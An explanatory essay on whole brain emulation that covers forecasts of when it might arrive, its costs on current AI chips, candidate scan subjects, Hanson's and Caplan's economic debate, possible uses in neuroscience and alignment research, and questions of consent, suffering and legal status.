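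Skipping the mouse emulation to save money would be a mistake. By Schons's figures, it would cost at most a tenth as much as a human emulation, and it would reveal mistakes before they caused a person's brain to be destroyed in a failed attempt.

A rushed project would be more likely to skip the larger mammal, which would be expensive and ethically controversial. But Sandberg and Bostrom say people should be able to recognise an emulated animal they knew. A dog's owner could tell whether the emulation responded to its name and old commands. Without that stage, the first serious test of whether a personality survives would be on a human.

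The temptation to skip steps depends on which capability arrives last. If it is computing, nobody can go straight from emulating a mouse to emulating a human, because no computer will be big enough. If it is neuroscience, big enough computers will already exist, and only caution will prevent the jump.

### A model of arrival dates

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned this reasoning into a probability calculation. A Monte Carlo model picks values for the uncertain quantities at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results are spread. Sandberg's program generated 100,000 possible futures. For each one it chose:

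- A level of detail, usually close to level 5, which determines how much computing speed the emulation needs.
- A budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely. The middle value is about $32 million.
- A curve for computing speed per dollar, fitted to a random sample of historical prices and levelling off eventually.
- A starting date for serious scanning work, at some point in the following 30 years.
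- The time that scanning then takes, which averages 10 years with a standard deviation of 10.
- The time that neuroscience takes from the same starting date, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

If C is the speed required, B the budget and M(t) the speed that a dollar buys in year t, the hardware is ready when:

M(t) × B = C

The emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

T(emulation) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))

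Sandberg also ran the model with an older set of computer prices, and with steady exponential growth that never levels off.

| Version | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Futures in which computers never become good enough | What comes last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main version | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| Older price data | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% |
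| Steady exponential growth | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None | Mostly hardware |

The steady-growth curve gives the latest dates because it follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster improvement after 2000. The median date moves by half a century depending on which curve one fits to the same kind of data.

The dates cover only the futures in which emulation arrives. Counting the 20% in which it doesn't, the main version of the model gives about a 40% chance of emulation by 2064. Even that estimate assumes that scientists will eventually learn to interpret scans.

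Sandberg found that early emulations varied widely in their level of detail. Some came early because the brain turned out to need little detail, and others because the project moved fast, had ample funding or benefited from favorable computer prices. The pattern was clearer among late emulations, which more often needed a lot of computing.

The model also estimates how many emulations $1 million worth of hardware could run when the first emulation arrives. If hardware is last, the number is between a thousandth and one. If scanning or neuroscience is last, it is often up to 1,000. It occasionally reaches many billions, in futures where the brain proves simple and the breakthrough comes after decades of falling computing prices. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take those extremes. He adds that if scanning is last, a few scanned brains might become the templates for many emulations.

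He also warns that the results largely reflect his own guesses, and some of those guesses now look doubtful. At El Capitan's price, the model's middle budget of $32 million would buy about 9 × 10^16 FLOPS, roughly 11,000 times less than the lower figure for level 5. A project willing to spend billions on a scan would hardly limit itself to $32 million of hardware, so the model probably has hardware coming last too often. It leaves out the price of the scan. It also ignores memory, assuming there would be enough of it years before there was enough speed, but memory is the tighter limit for an event-driven emulation. At El Capitan's price, enough memory for fixed synapses would cost about $300 million, which is within the model's budget range. A new version with larger budgets and simpler neurons would have neuroscience coming last more often.

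*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, credits Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap with a 50% probability of emulation by 2064. That figure almost certainly comes from the 2014 model. It matches the model's main result exactly, though the report's appendix doesn't cite the model. The report also leaves out Sandberg's condition that the probability assumes emulation will arrive at all.

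### Schons's budget and dates

Schons thinks a well-tested model of a small animal's brain, with under a million neurons, could be ready between about 2029 and 2034. If that works, he optimistically estimates that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

Schons's estimates are very uncertain. Either project could easily cost ten times as much. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would put the first human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. This range begins close to Sandberg's median date, but the agreement is weak evidence because both forecasts rely heavily on judgement and Schons thanks Sandberg for his help.

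Schons's budget of "tens of billions" for the whole human project is also hard to reconcile with his estimate of about $100 billion for the first human connectome. That estimate uses current prices for microscopes and storage, so the budget only works if equipment gets several times cheaper. For the mouse, he expects the connectome to take up a few hundred million of the $1 billion. If the human connectome took up a similar share, say a quarter, the total would be about $400 billion, though much of the neuroscience would already be paid for by then. A figure in the low hundreds of billions at today's prices seems more consistent with the rest of his argument.

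Schons forecasts a generic emulation because he expects researchers to combine data from many brains. An emulation of a particular individual would come later or need a better scan.

Funding may arrive unevenly. Sandberg and Bostrom expect large companies to take an interest once researchers have demonstrated the main technologies and can show a believable route to profit, provided the companies can own what they develop. A convincing emulation of a fish or mouse could therefore bring in far more money than the field has ever had. Money helps most in scaling up methods that already work, and most of the new funding would go there.

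### Could AI cut the work to about a year?

Advanced AI will probably exist before a human emulation does. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, reports that emulations will not come soon and, if they come at all, will probably arrive in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It adds that AI could speed up their arrival. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected in early 2026 that AGI would arrive in about 2033, using a definition that is fairly easy to meet. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Neither date is later than Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

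Sarma and colleagues cite a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months. Biologists already use AI for more than tracing neurons. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models for reading the literature, writing and coding almost as often as they acknowledge using specialised tools such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

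Even if AI could do all the thinking, including designing experiments, writing the software and correcting every tracing error, the physical work would still take time.

1. Laboratories would have to measure how human neurons change with experience. They could grow neurons from stem cells, stimulate them, preserve them and read out their molecules. The neurons need one to three months to mature. A million of these measurements might cost $100 million and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion, and nobody knows how many a good set of learning rules would take.
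2. The makers would have to scan at least one mouse, build its emulation and compare the two. An optimistic estimate for each attempt is two months.
3. Technicians would have to process the human brain. With expansion microscopy they would cut it into about 1.2 million blocks, each of which needs four to five days of soaking, setting, swelling and staining. The chemistry alone would take at least several weeks, however many people and robots worked on it.

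Imaging the blocks in a year would take the 16,000 hypothetical fast microscopes, and doing it in three months would take about four times as many. Manufacturers now make perhaps a few hundred comparable microscopes a year, so somebody would first have to build factories to make them. If each block took an hour and a half to handle, the blocks would also need about 900 person-years of laboratory work, or robots that could do it.

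Together, these steps would take about six months if everything works the first time and the project can spend around $10 billion on equipment, but more than a year is more likely. The schedule starts when AI this capable exists and somebody decides to pay for the project, so it contradicts Schons's dates only if both happen well before the 2040s.

Schons is sceptical that AI would shorten the whole process this much. He expects it to speed up some steps enormously, but the process has dozens of interdependent steps, and any of them can fail. Many also rely on practical skills that take years to learn at the bench. He points out that a new discovery could make the job bigger.

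Both sides agree that work on tissue limits the speed of progress, but they disagree mainly about how often that work would have to be repeated. Schons has the better case on this, especially for an emulation that learns. Measuring how far a mouse emulation drifts in a month takes a month if it runs at normal speed. A year looks possible for an emulation with fixed synapses, but even with very good AI, several years seems more realistic for one that learns and stays recognisably the same person.

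AI would also change which capability comes last. If it solved the neuroscience quickly, imaging would come last, and the date of the first emulation would depend on how soon someone was willing to pay for the microscopes.

### How many copies could run on the first day

A finished emulation is a file, so its owners could start another copy as soon as they had the hardware. The number of copies is roughly:

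copies = world stock of AI chips × share used for emulation ÷ chips per emulation

*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, put the stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. At that rate, the stock would reach about 40 million in late 2026 and a little over 100 million a year later, close to the 100 million that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts for the end of 2027.

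The table shows how many copies 40 million H100-equivalents could run. The lowest chip count is for a compact emulation with fixed synapses, and the highest is for one that learns and stores everything at full precision.

| Share of the world's AI chips | 20,000 chips each | 35,000 chips each | 70,000 chips each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 20 | 11 | 5 |
| 10% | 200 | 114 | 57 |
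| 100% | 2,000 | 1,142 | 571 |

If a working emulation appeared tomorrow, its owners could therefore probably run between one copy and a few dozen. A single large AI company could supply the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, enough for 87 copies at 20,000 chips each or 24 at 70,000, if it used them for nothing else.

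These numbers are rough because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by how many 8-bit operations a chip can do per second, while an emulation is limited mainly by memory. Newer chips may have more or less memory for the same speed. Each copy also needs its chips close together, so spare chips in scattered locations could not run one.

The stock of AI chips will have changed by the time anyone has an emulation to copy. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That can't continue for decades, but if the total stock grew by only 30% a year for twenty years, it would reach about 7.6 billion H100-equivalents. One per cent of that could run about 3,800 copies at 20,000 chips each, or about 1,100 at 70,000. The copies would all start out as the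 same person unless several people had been scanned by then.

The emulation's level of detail could matter more than growth in the supply of chips. Running one person's emulation at human speed would take about 30 million H100s if it were as demanding as the mouse cortex simulation, even with every chip working at its full rate. That would be about three-quarters of the world's stock in late 2026.

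## Who would be scanned first, what it would cost to run them and why

Every copy of the first emulation would start with one person's memories, skills and faults. A project spending billions of dollars on a scan will therefore want to choose that person carefully, but it may have few candidates because the scan destroys the brain.

### Candidates for the first scan

A terminally ill volunteer is the most practical choice. Someone with a few months to live gives up less than a healthy person would, and can still take the memory and personality tests that researchers will later give the emulation. The volunteer could also accept a genetic treatment that makes neurons produce barcodes. The illness would have to spare the brain, so a patient with heart failure would be a better choice than one with dementia.

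Timing is the main difficulty. Technicians need to pump in the fixative soon after the heart stops, and nobody can predict when it will stop. Where the law allows assisted dying, the patient could choose the day and the team could be ready. But if the fixative itself caused the death, a prosecutor might treat the procedure as a killing, even with the patient's consent.

Another option is to scan the brain of a cryonics patient. Cryonics organisations keep people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) thought that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, if it were easier to get legal permission to dissect and experiment on their brains. He suggested that patients who wanted this should say so explicitly.

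Nobody would have to die for a scan of a stored brain, but a person who agreed to storage did not necessarily agree to be emulated. The tissue may have decayed before it was cooled, and the person probably never took any tests that could be compared with the emulation's results. If the emulation talked nonsense, its makers couldn't tell whether the storage, the scan or the model was at fault. Stored brains would therefore be better for practising the scan than for showing that an emulation matches its original.

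The project could also pick someone for their abilities. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers, and later ones to be younger people who learn more easily. An expert's skills are easy to test, but a healthy expert would give up decades of life for a procedure that had never worked on a human.

The first subject may well be a terminally ill expert, perhaps a scientist who helped to build the project or a rich person who paid for it. Such a volunteer would understand the risks better than most patients but might also find it harder to back out. If the first emulation is generic, as Schons expects, the project will not have to choose a single person.

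### What an hour of thought would cost

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour. For the 20,000 chips that could hold a compact fixed-synapse emulation, that comes to:

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour

At human speed, an emulation would cost $40,000 per hour of thought. At five times human speed, it would cost $8,000 per hour of thought, although the chips probably can't read their memory fast enough for that. A slower emulation costs more per thought because it occupies the same chips for longer.

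| Emulation | H100s | Cost per hour of thought at human speed | Cost per hour of thought at a tenth of human speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed synapses, compact | 20,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Fixed synapses, full precision | 35,000 | $70,000 | $700,000 |
| Learns, mixed precision | 55,000 | $110,000 | $1.1 million |
| Learns, full precision | 70,000 | $140,000 | $1.4 million |

A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. The compact emulation would cost 200 times as much at human speed, or $80 million for a 2,000-hour working year instead of $400,000. At the optimistic speed, it would cost 40 times as much as the professional.

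Even that assumes the operators don't pay for the emulation to sleep. They could avoid that expense by saving a well-rested state and starting each day's work from it. Hanson calls copies that end after a short task "spurs" and estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three, although whatever a spur learns is lost.

Electricity is a small part of the bill. The 20,000 chips draw up to 14 megawatts, which at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $1,100 an hour before cooling. Most of the rest is for hardware, so the price should fall as chips and memory get cheaper. The compact emulation would cost as little as the professional after about 15 years if the total halved every two years, or about 23 years if it halved every three.

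AI models are already far cheaper than emulations would be. A 2,000-word memo takes about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce one at a time. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, the memo costs 3 to 9 cents. An emulated person who spent four hours on it would cost $160,000, or roughly two to five million times as much. Even if the model first produced a hundred times as much text in reasoning, the memo would cost less than $10.

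The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a large AI model that needs 8 to 16 chips, or 200 copies of one that needs 100. Nobody would pay for an emulation to do work that an AI model can do just as well.

### Hanson's labour argument

The best-known economic case for emulation starts from the opposite assumption, that people will know how to copy a mind before they know how to design one. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson relies on these premises:

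- AI is hard: computers become as powerful as the brain well before anyone can write software with human intelligence.
- Copying is easier than designing: engineers can move a mind to a computer without understanding how it thinks, much as programmers can move software to a new machine if they know the language it is written in.
- Human labour stays valuable: other machines make people more productive but can't replace them.
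- Some people will volunteer, even if the scan destroys their brains.
- Copies are quick to make and ready to work, with no childhood or training.

In his example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer. She accepts if the copy could earn enough to cover its hardware and still have a life she considers worth living. The copy might even borrow money for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Making another copy is worthwhile as long as contract lawyers earn more than her minimum, so their pay falls to the lowest amount that any capable emulated lawyer will accept. A few willing people are enough to cause this, and a large share of contract lawyers could end up being copies of one woman.

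Lenders would look for capable people who were content to work for very little, so those people's values would spread. Hanson still thought almost everyone could gain, because total wealth would grow and people who owned shares in the new economy could stop working and still get richer. He therefore opposed a ban and recommended taxing emulations and their copies if politicians had to act.

*The Age of Em* describes a whole economy of emulations. Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 people have been scanned to compete for jobs, and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will fall to no more than about four times the cost of hardware and utilities.

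None of this could begin at today's prices, because a copy of the lawyer would have to earn at least $40,000 an hour to pay for its chips. Hanson's 1994 example of a brain model needed 10^15 instructions a second and 10^15 bits of fast memory, which is 125 terabytes. About 1,560 H100s could hold that, and together they would cost $3,100 an hour. Even this emulation would cost about 16 times as much as a human professional, so the first emulations would start Hanson's economy only if hardware became much cheaper while human labour stayed in demand.

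### Caplan's criticism and Hanson's reply

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, accepts the technology for the sake of argument but thinks Hanson is wrong about who would be copied. In a review on the economics site Econlib, he asks why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Most of Hanson's predictions rest on analogies with ordinary people, so they would fail if the emulations were nothing like ordinary people.

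Caplan also expects the emulations to be slaves. Employers today rarely use pain to motivate workers because they would quit, but an emulation can't quit. He points out that Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution and still built a bomb. In a follow-up on Econlib (2016), he adds that copying would remove the main selfish reason to treat workers well, which is that employers don't know how much each worker can do. An owner could make a few dozen copies, threaten their lives to see how much they could achieve, and then demand as much from every other copy.

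Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had never ruled out slavery but saw no good reason to expect it for most emulations. He argued that most people in history were not slaves, even when competition was strong, and that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. His best analogy for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive, and fear of torture does not motivate them. He accepted that emulations might be somewhat more submissive than people today, but noted that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850 and were still recognisably human. *The Age of Em* adds that slave owners would gain little when free emulations cost barely more than their hardware.

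Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, says that Robin Hanson's summary of the research on slavery includes some statements that are "simply wrong" and others that historians could reasonably contest.

Later, in *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson argued that because the first scans destroy the brain, the people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. This argument leaves out people who are already dead, including the cryonics patients he had suggested in 1994. Volunteers could also be wrong to expect decent treatment.

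Hanson has the better argument about creative work, but Caplan is right that copying changes an employer's incentives. An employer who drives a human worker to a breakdown loses the worker, but an emulation's owner can restore it from a backup and try something else. Running 30 copies of the compact emulation would cost $1.2 million an hour, which would discourage such experiments at first, but once hardware was cheap, the law would have to prevent them.

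The two economists also disagree about growth. Hanson predicts that an economy of emulations would double every month, while Caplan would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's annual growth rate, because he expects obstacles such as zoning laws and scarce natural resources. A handful of emulations that cost $40,000 an hour to run would have no visible effect on growth.

### Now that AI does much of the work

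Hanson's premise that AI is hard to build has failed. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that a key assumption of *The Age of Em* was that emulations would arrive before human-level AI built by the usual methods, even if emulations took many centuries. He reasoned that at past rates of progress, such AI would take centuries too. The book assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. As of 2026, AI models do much of the programming, writing and mathematics that people used to do, and human emulation is still decades away.

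Hanson's 1994 essay was more accurate about which jobs would be automated first. He expected uploads with crude eyes and fingers to start in trades such as writing novels and doing mathematics, and thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. AI models, which have no bodies, started with the same kinds of work.

In an essay written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, Hanson still guessed that emulations were "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human-level intelligence first. He also wrote, in a post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, that AI could transform the economy in the form of emulations, "but perhaps also in more alien forms". In 2026 he spoke about *The Age of Em* again, at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

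One of his arguments for emulations, made on Overcoming Bias, is that ordinary software has had an unfair advantage because it runs on computers that keep improving, while human minds run on brains that don't. Emulation would put both on the same hardware. But the first emulations would use nearly all of their computing power to reproduce biology, so they would still be at a large disadvantage. They would need a much simpler design to compete, and AI developers would be improving their own designs in the meantime.

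The premises about copying have held up, but they now apply to AI. A company can train a model once and run thousands of copies, as Hanson expected of emulated lawyers. In 1994 he wrote that people with loyal AIs as skilled as themselves would have hardly any reason to work except for pleasure. His advice for both AI and emulations was to own a broad mix of assets and not depend on wages. On Overcoming Bias he has since proposed that workers insure themselves by buying assets that pay out only if machines take most jobs, for example if the share of people in the labour force falls from over 35% to under 10% in less than ten years.

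That leaves work for which the customer wants a particular person. A company might pay for a few hours with its dead founder, or readers might pay for one last novel by a favourite author. These markets could support only a few emulations.

### Neuroscience and drug testing

Researchers could learn things from an emulation that they can't learn from a living brain. They could record every neuron, switch off any group of cells and then restore the original state. To test a drug, they could run the same brain twice from the same moment, once with the drug and once without. Any difference beyond random noise would be due to the drug.

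Researchers can only test a drug on an emulation if it includes whatever the drug acts on. A spiking model has no receptors for an antidepressant to block, so they would have to decide in advance how the drug changed each neuron, which is much of what they wanted to find out. An emulation with detailed chemistry would be more useful but far more expensive to run, and it still wouldn't show whether the drug damaged the liver.

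Antidepressants take weeks to work, so the emulation would also need lasting plasticity. Running it for eight weeks at human speed, or 1,344 hours, would cost about $150–190 million at $110,000 to $140,000 an hour. The comparison run without the drug would cost the same again. Even a thousand copies would test the drug on only one person's brain.

Researchers could answer many of the same questions with emulations of mice, or of parts of a human brain, for less money and with fewer ethical problems. Emulations of whole human brains would be most useful for studying conditions that depend on language or a person's own account of their experience, such as delusions. But to study delusions, researchers would have to cause them in an emulated person who might really suffer.

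### Survival of the person

Some people would want to be emulated so that they could go on living. Hanson wrote that saved copies could give near-immortality to uploads who could afford it. A dying volunteer may think that even a small chance of survival is worth taking.

Wanting to survive would be a poor reason to go first. The compact emulation would cost about $350 million a year to run continuously, and it would keep forgetting its new experiences. Someone who mainly wanted to survive would do better to have their brain preserved as well as possible and wait until emulation worked reliably. If they had already been scanned, the file could stay on disks until computers were cheaper.

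People who want to survive are therefore more likely to pay for better preservation than for the first emulation. The exception is a very rich person who is dying and does not trust preserved tissue, or the people looking after it, to last for decades.

### Trusted researchers as software

Emulation might also help people control advanced AI. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and some fear that AI will improve faster than their field. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, has presented a plan that he thinks might produce human uploads before 2040 if funding were unlimited. The dialogue *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* explains that the plan is appealing because society could run uploaded alignment researchers faster, and because an upload of a person might be easier to trust than a language model.

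In a discussion of the plan with Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Davidad gives about a 70% chance that proteins in neurons' membranes will be a serious obstacle, because a scan must show how much of each important type is present. He gives about a 30% chance that glia will be a serious obstacle. X-rays from a particle accelerator might scan a human brain in about a year, but they can distinguish very few types of protein. Expansion microscopy can distinguish more but is slower.

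To test the method, davidad suggests using brain organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record an organoid's activity, then slice and scan the organoid and check whether a model built from the scan behaves the same way. The dialogue also discusses the danger that a team will keep adjusting parameters until a wrong model fits the data.

Even if the technical plan worked, human emulations would probably be too expensive and arrive too late, after AI that can do most research. A hundred emulated researchers would need 2 million H100s and cost $4 million an hour, enough to hire 20,000 human researchers at $200 an hour. Those humans couldn't all think like the best person in the field, but emulations running at roughly human speed wouldn't think faster than that person.

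It's also unclear how far anyone could trust an emulated researcher. An honest person might change after being copied thousands of times and cut off from their family, and small errors in the emulation's learning rules could distort their judgement. Developers can inspect and retrain an AI model in ways that nobody has tried on an emulated brain.

Two related proposals would use fewer emulations. In the first, engineers would gradually make one emulated person much more intelligent, hoping that the person would keep human values. But even common drugs can alter a personality, and raising intelligence far beyond the human range would be a much larger intervention. In the second, researchers would study an emulation as a working example of human values. They can already interview living people and study what people have written, so an emulation would be useful only if it revealed something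 these methods miss.

The case for emulated researchers is strongest if governments agree to halt AI development. The emulations would then have no competition from better AI, and there would be time to build them. But building them would take a year or more, and the halt would have to last at least that long, probably much longer.

### Could the research make AI more dangerous?

Some critics think emulation research would increase the danger from AI, because scientists will understand parts of the brain long before they can copy all of it. If they discovered how the cortex learns so much from so few examples, AI companies could use the method immediately, while a human emulation might still be decades away. On this view, the research does harm until it produces a complete emulation, which it may never do.

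The critics also object to using machine learning to fill gaps in a brain model. The resulting model might act like a person for 30 seconds and then drift, because its learning rules came from training rather than from a brain. Developers would then have a capable AI system with some human parts but without the human values that were supposed to make it safe.

It is reasonable to worry that research into the brain's learning rules could speed up AI, but a wiring map alone is much less useful to AI developers. Neuroscience has also contributed little to recent AI progress compared with computing power and engineering. By one rough estimate, $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. That figure is an average, though, and may hide a small chance of serious harm, because a major discovery about learning could have a much larger effect.

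### Consent and suffering

The emulation will experience the results of a scan that the volunteer agreed to. It will probably remember agreeing but may feel differently once it wakes up without a body, so its makers should ask for its consent again as soon as it can answer. This won't work well if its synapses can't change, because it would soon forget the question and its reply.

Before the scan, the volunteer could write instructions on how many copies the project may run, which experiments are acceptable and when to stop. An independent person would need the power to enforce them. The instructions should cover emulations that can't communicate, since the first attempt may well produce one.

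Hanson thought that most "proto-uploads" would go mad or attempt suicide. These are brain models that get important details wrong, such as the hormonal control of emotions. He thought even a good upload would do the same if it had no connection to the world. A defective model might suffer without being able to express it, and there is no agreed test for whether it feels anything.

Sandberg's *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014) recommends assuming that an emulated brain could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. He also applies this to animals, so a project that emulated hundreds of mice on the way to a human would have to consider their welfare. He points out that operators could prevent pain by completely blocking the pain system. But they would have to know which activity was pain, and it might look different in a badly damaged model.

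The safest precaution is to pause the emulation at the first sign of distress. A paused emulation experiences nothing, and its makers can look for the fault in the saved file. Testing in very short runs would also limit how long it could suffer, unless its makers restarted the same distressed state many times, since each run might repeat the experience.

### The right to be stopped or kept running

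An emulation that can speak might ask to be shut down permanently. Hanson expects that emulations will usually have a right to suicide. To honor that right, the host would have to delete every backup, or at least promise never to run one. The project might resist after spending billions on the scan, and the emulation might have changed its mind had it kept running.

A right to keep running would be much more expensive. If a sponsor lost interest after a year, the emulated person would still need about $350 million a year to keep running. Storing the file would cost very little by comparison, so a project could reasonably promise to keep the emulation safe and restart it when computing became affordable. It could also set aside money for this before the scan, so that the promise did not depend on future funding.

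Copies make this harder. Hanson thinks an emulation would see the end of a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting a few hours, as people do when they drink too much at a party. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* doubts that copies would accept deletion so calmly, because each would be fully aware and have its own identity. The copies may well disagree with one another. A person who agreed in the morning to be copied could find that afternoon that she was the copy due for deletion.

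### Legal status

The law would probably treat the original person as dead. Their property would pass to heirs, any marriage would end, and the emulation would own nothing, including its own file. The emulation might not count as a research subject either, since American federal rules on human research, for example, protect only living individuals.

Caplan doubts that the law would improve quickly. He predicts on Econlib (2016) that people would treat emulations worse than they treat most mammals, and more like video game characters, because people often lose sympathy for something once they learn it is a machine. The public might be kinder to the first emulation, which would have a name and perhaps a grieving family who spoke to it every day.

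Hanson warned in 1994 that treating uploads as property would be especially unwise, because slaves and other segregated groups sometimes revolt, while groups that live and trade with everyone else rarely do. A single emulation that needs 20,000 chips is no threat, so its makers would have little selfish reason to follow this advice.

If emulations had full legal personhood, each copy could vote, and the rich could buy elections by making copies. If one copy committed a crime, a court would have to decide which copies to punish. Hanson suggested holding all the copies responsible and letting them insure one another against fines.

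Not all these questions would have to be settled before the first emulation is run. A court could appoint a guardian, as courts already do for people who can't make their own decisions. The guardian would have the power to see the records, order a pause and refuse new copies. The volunteer could choose the guardian before the scan, and the host could accept the arrangement by contract even if the law still treated the emulation as a file.
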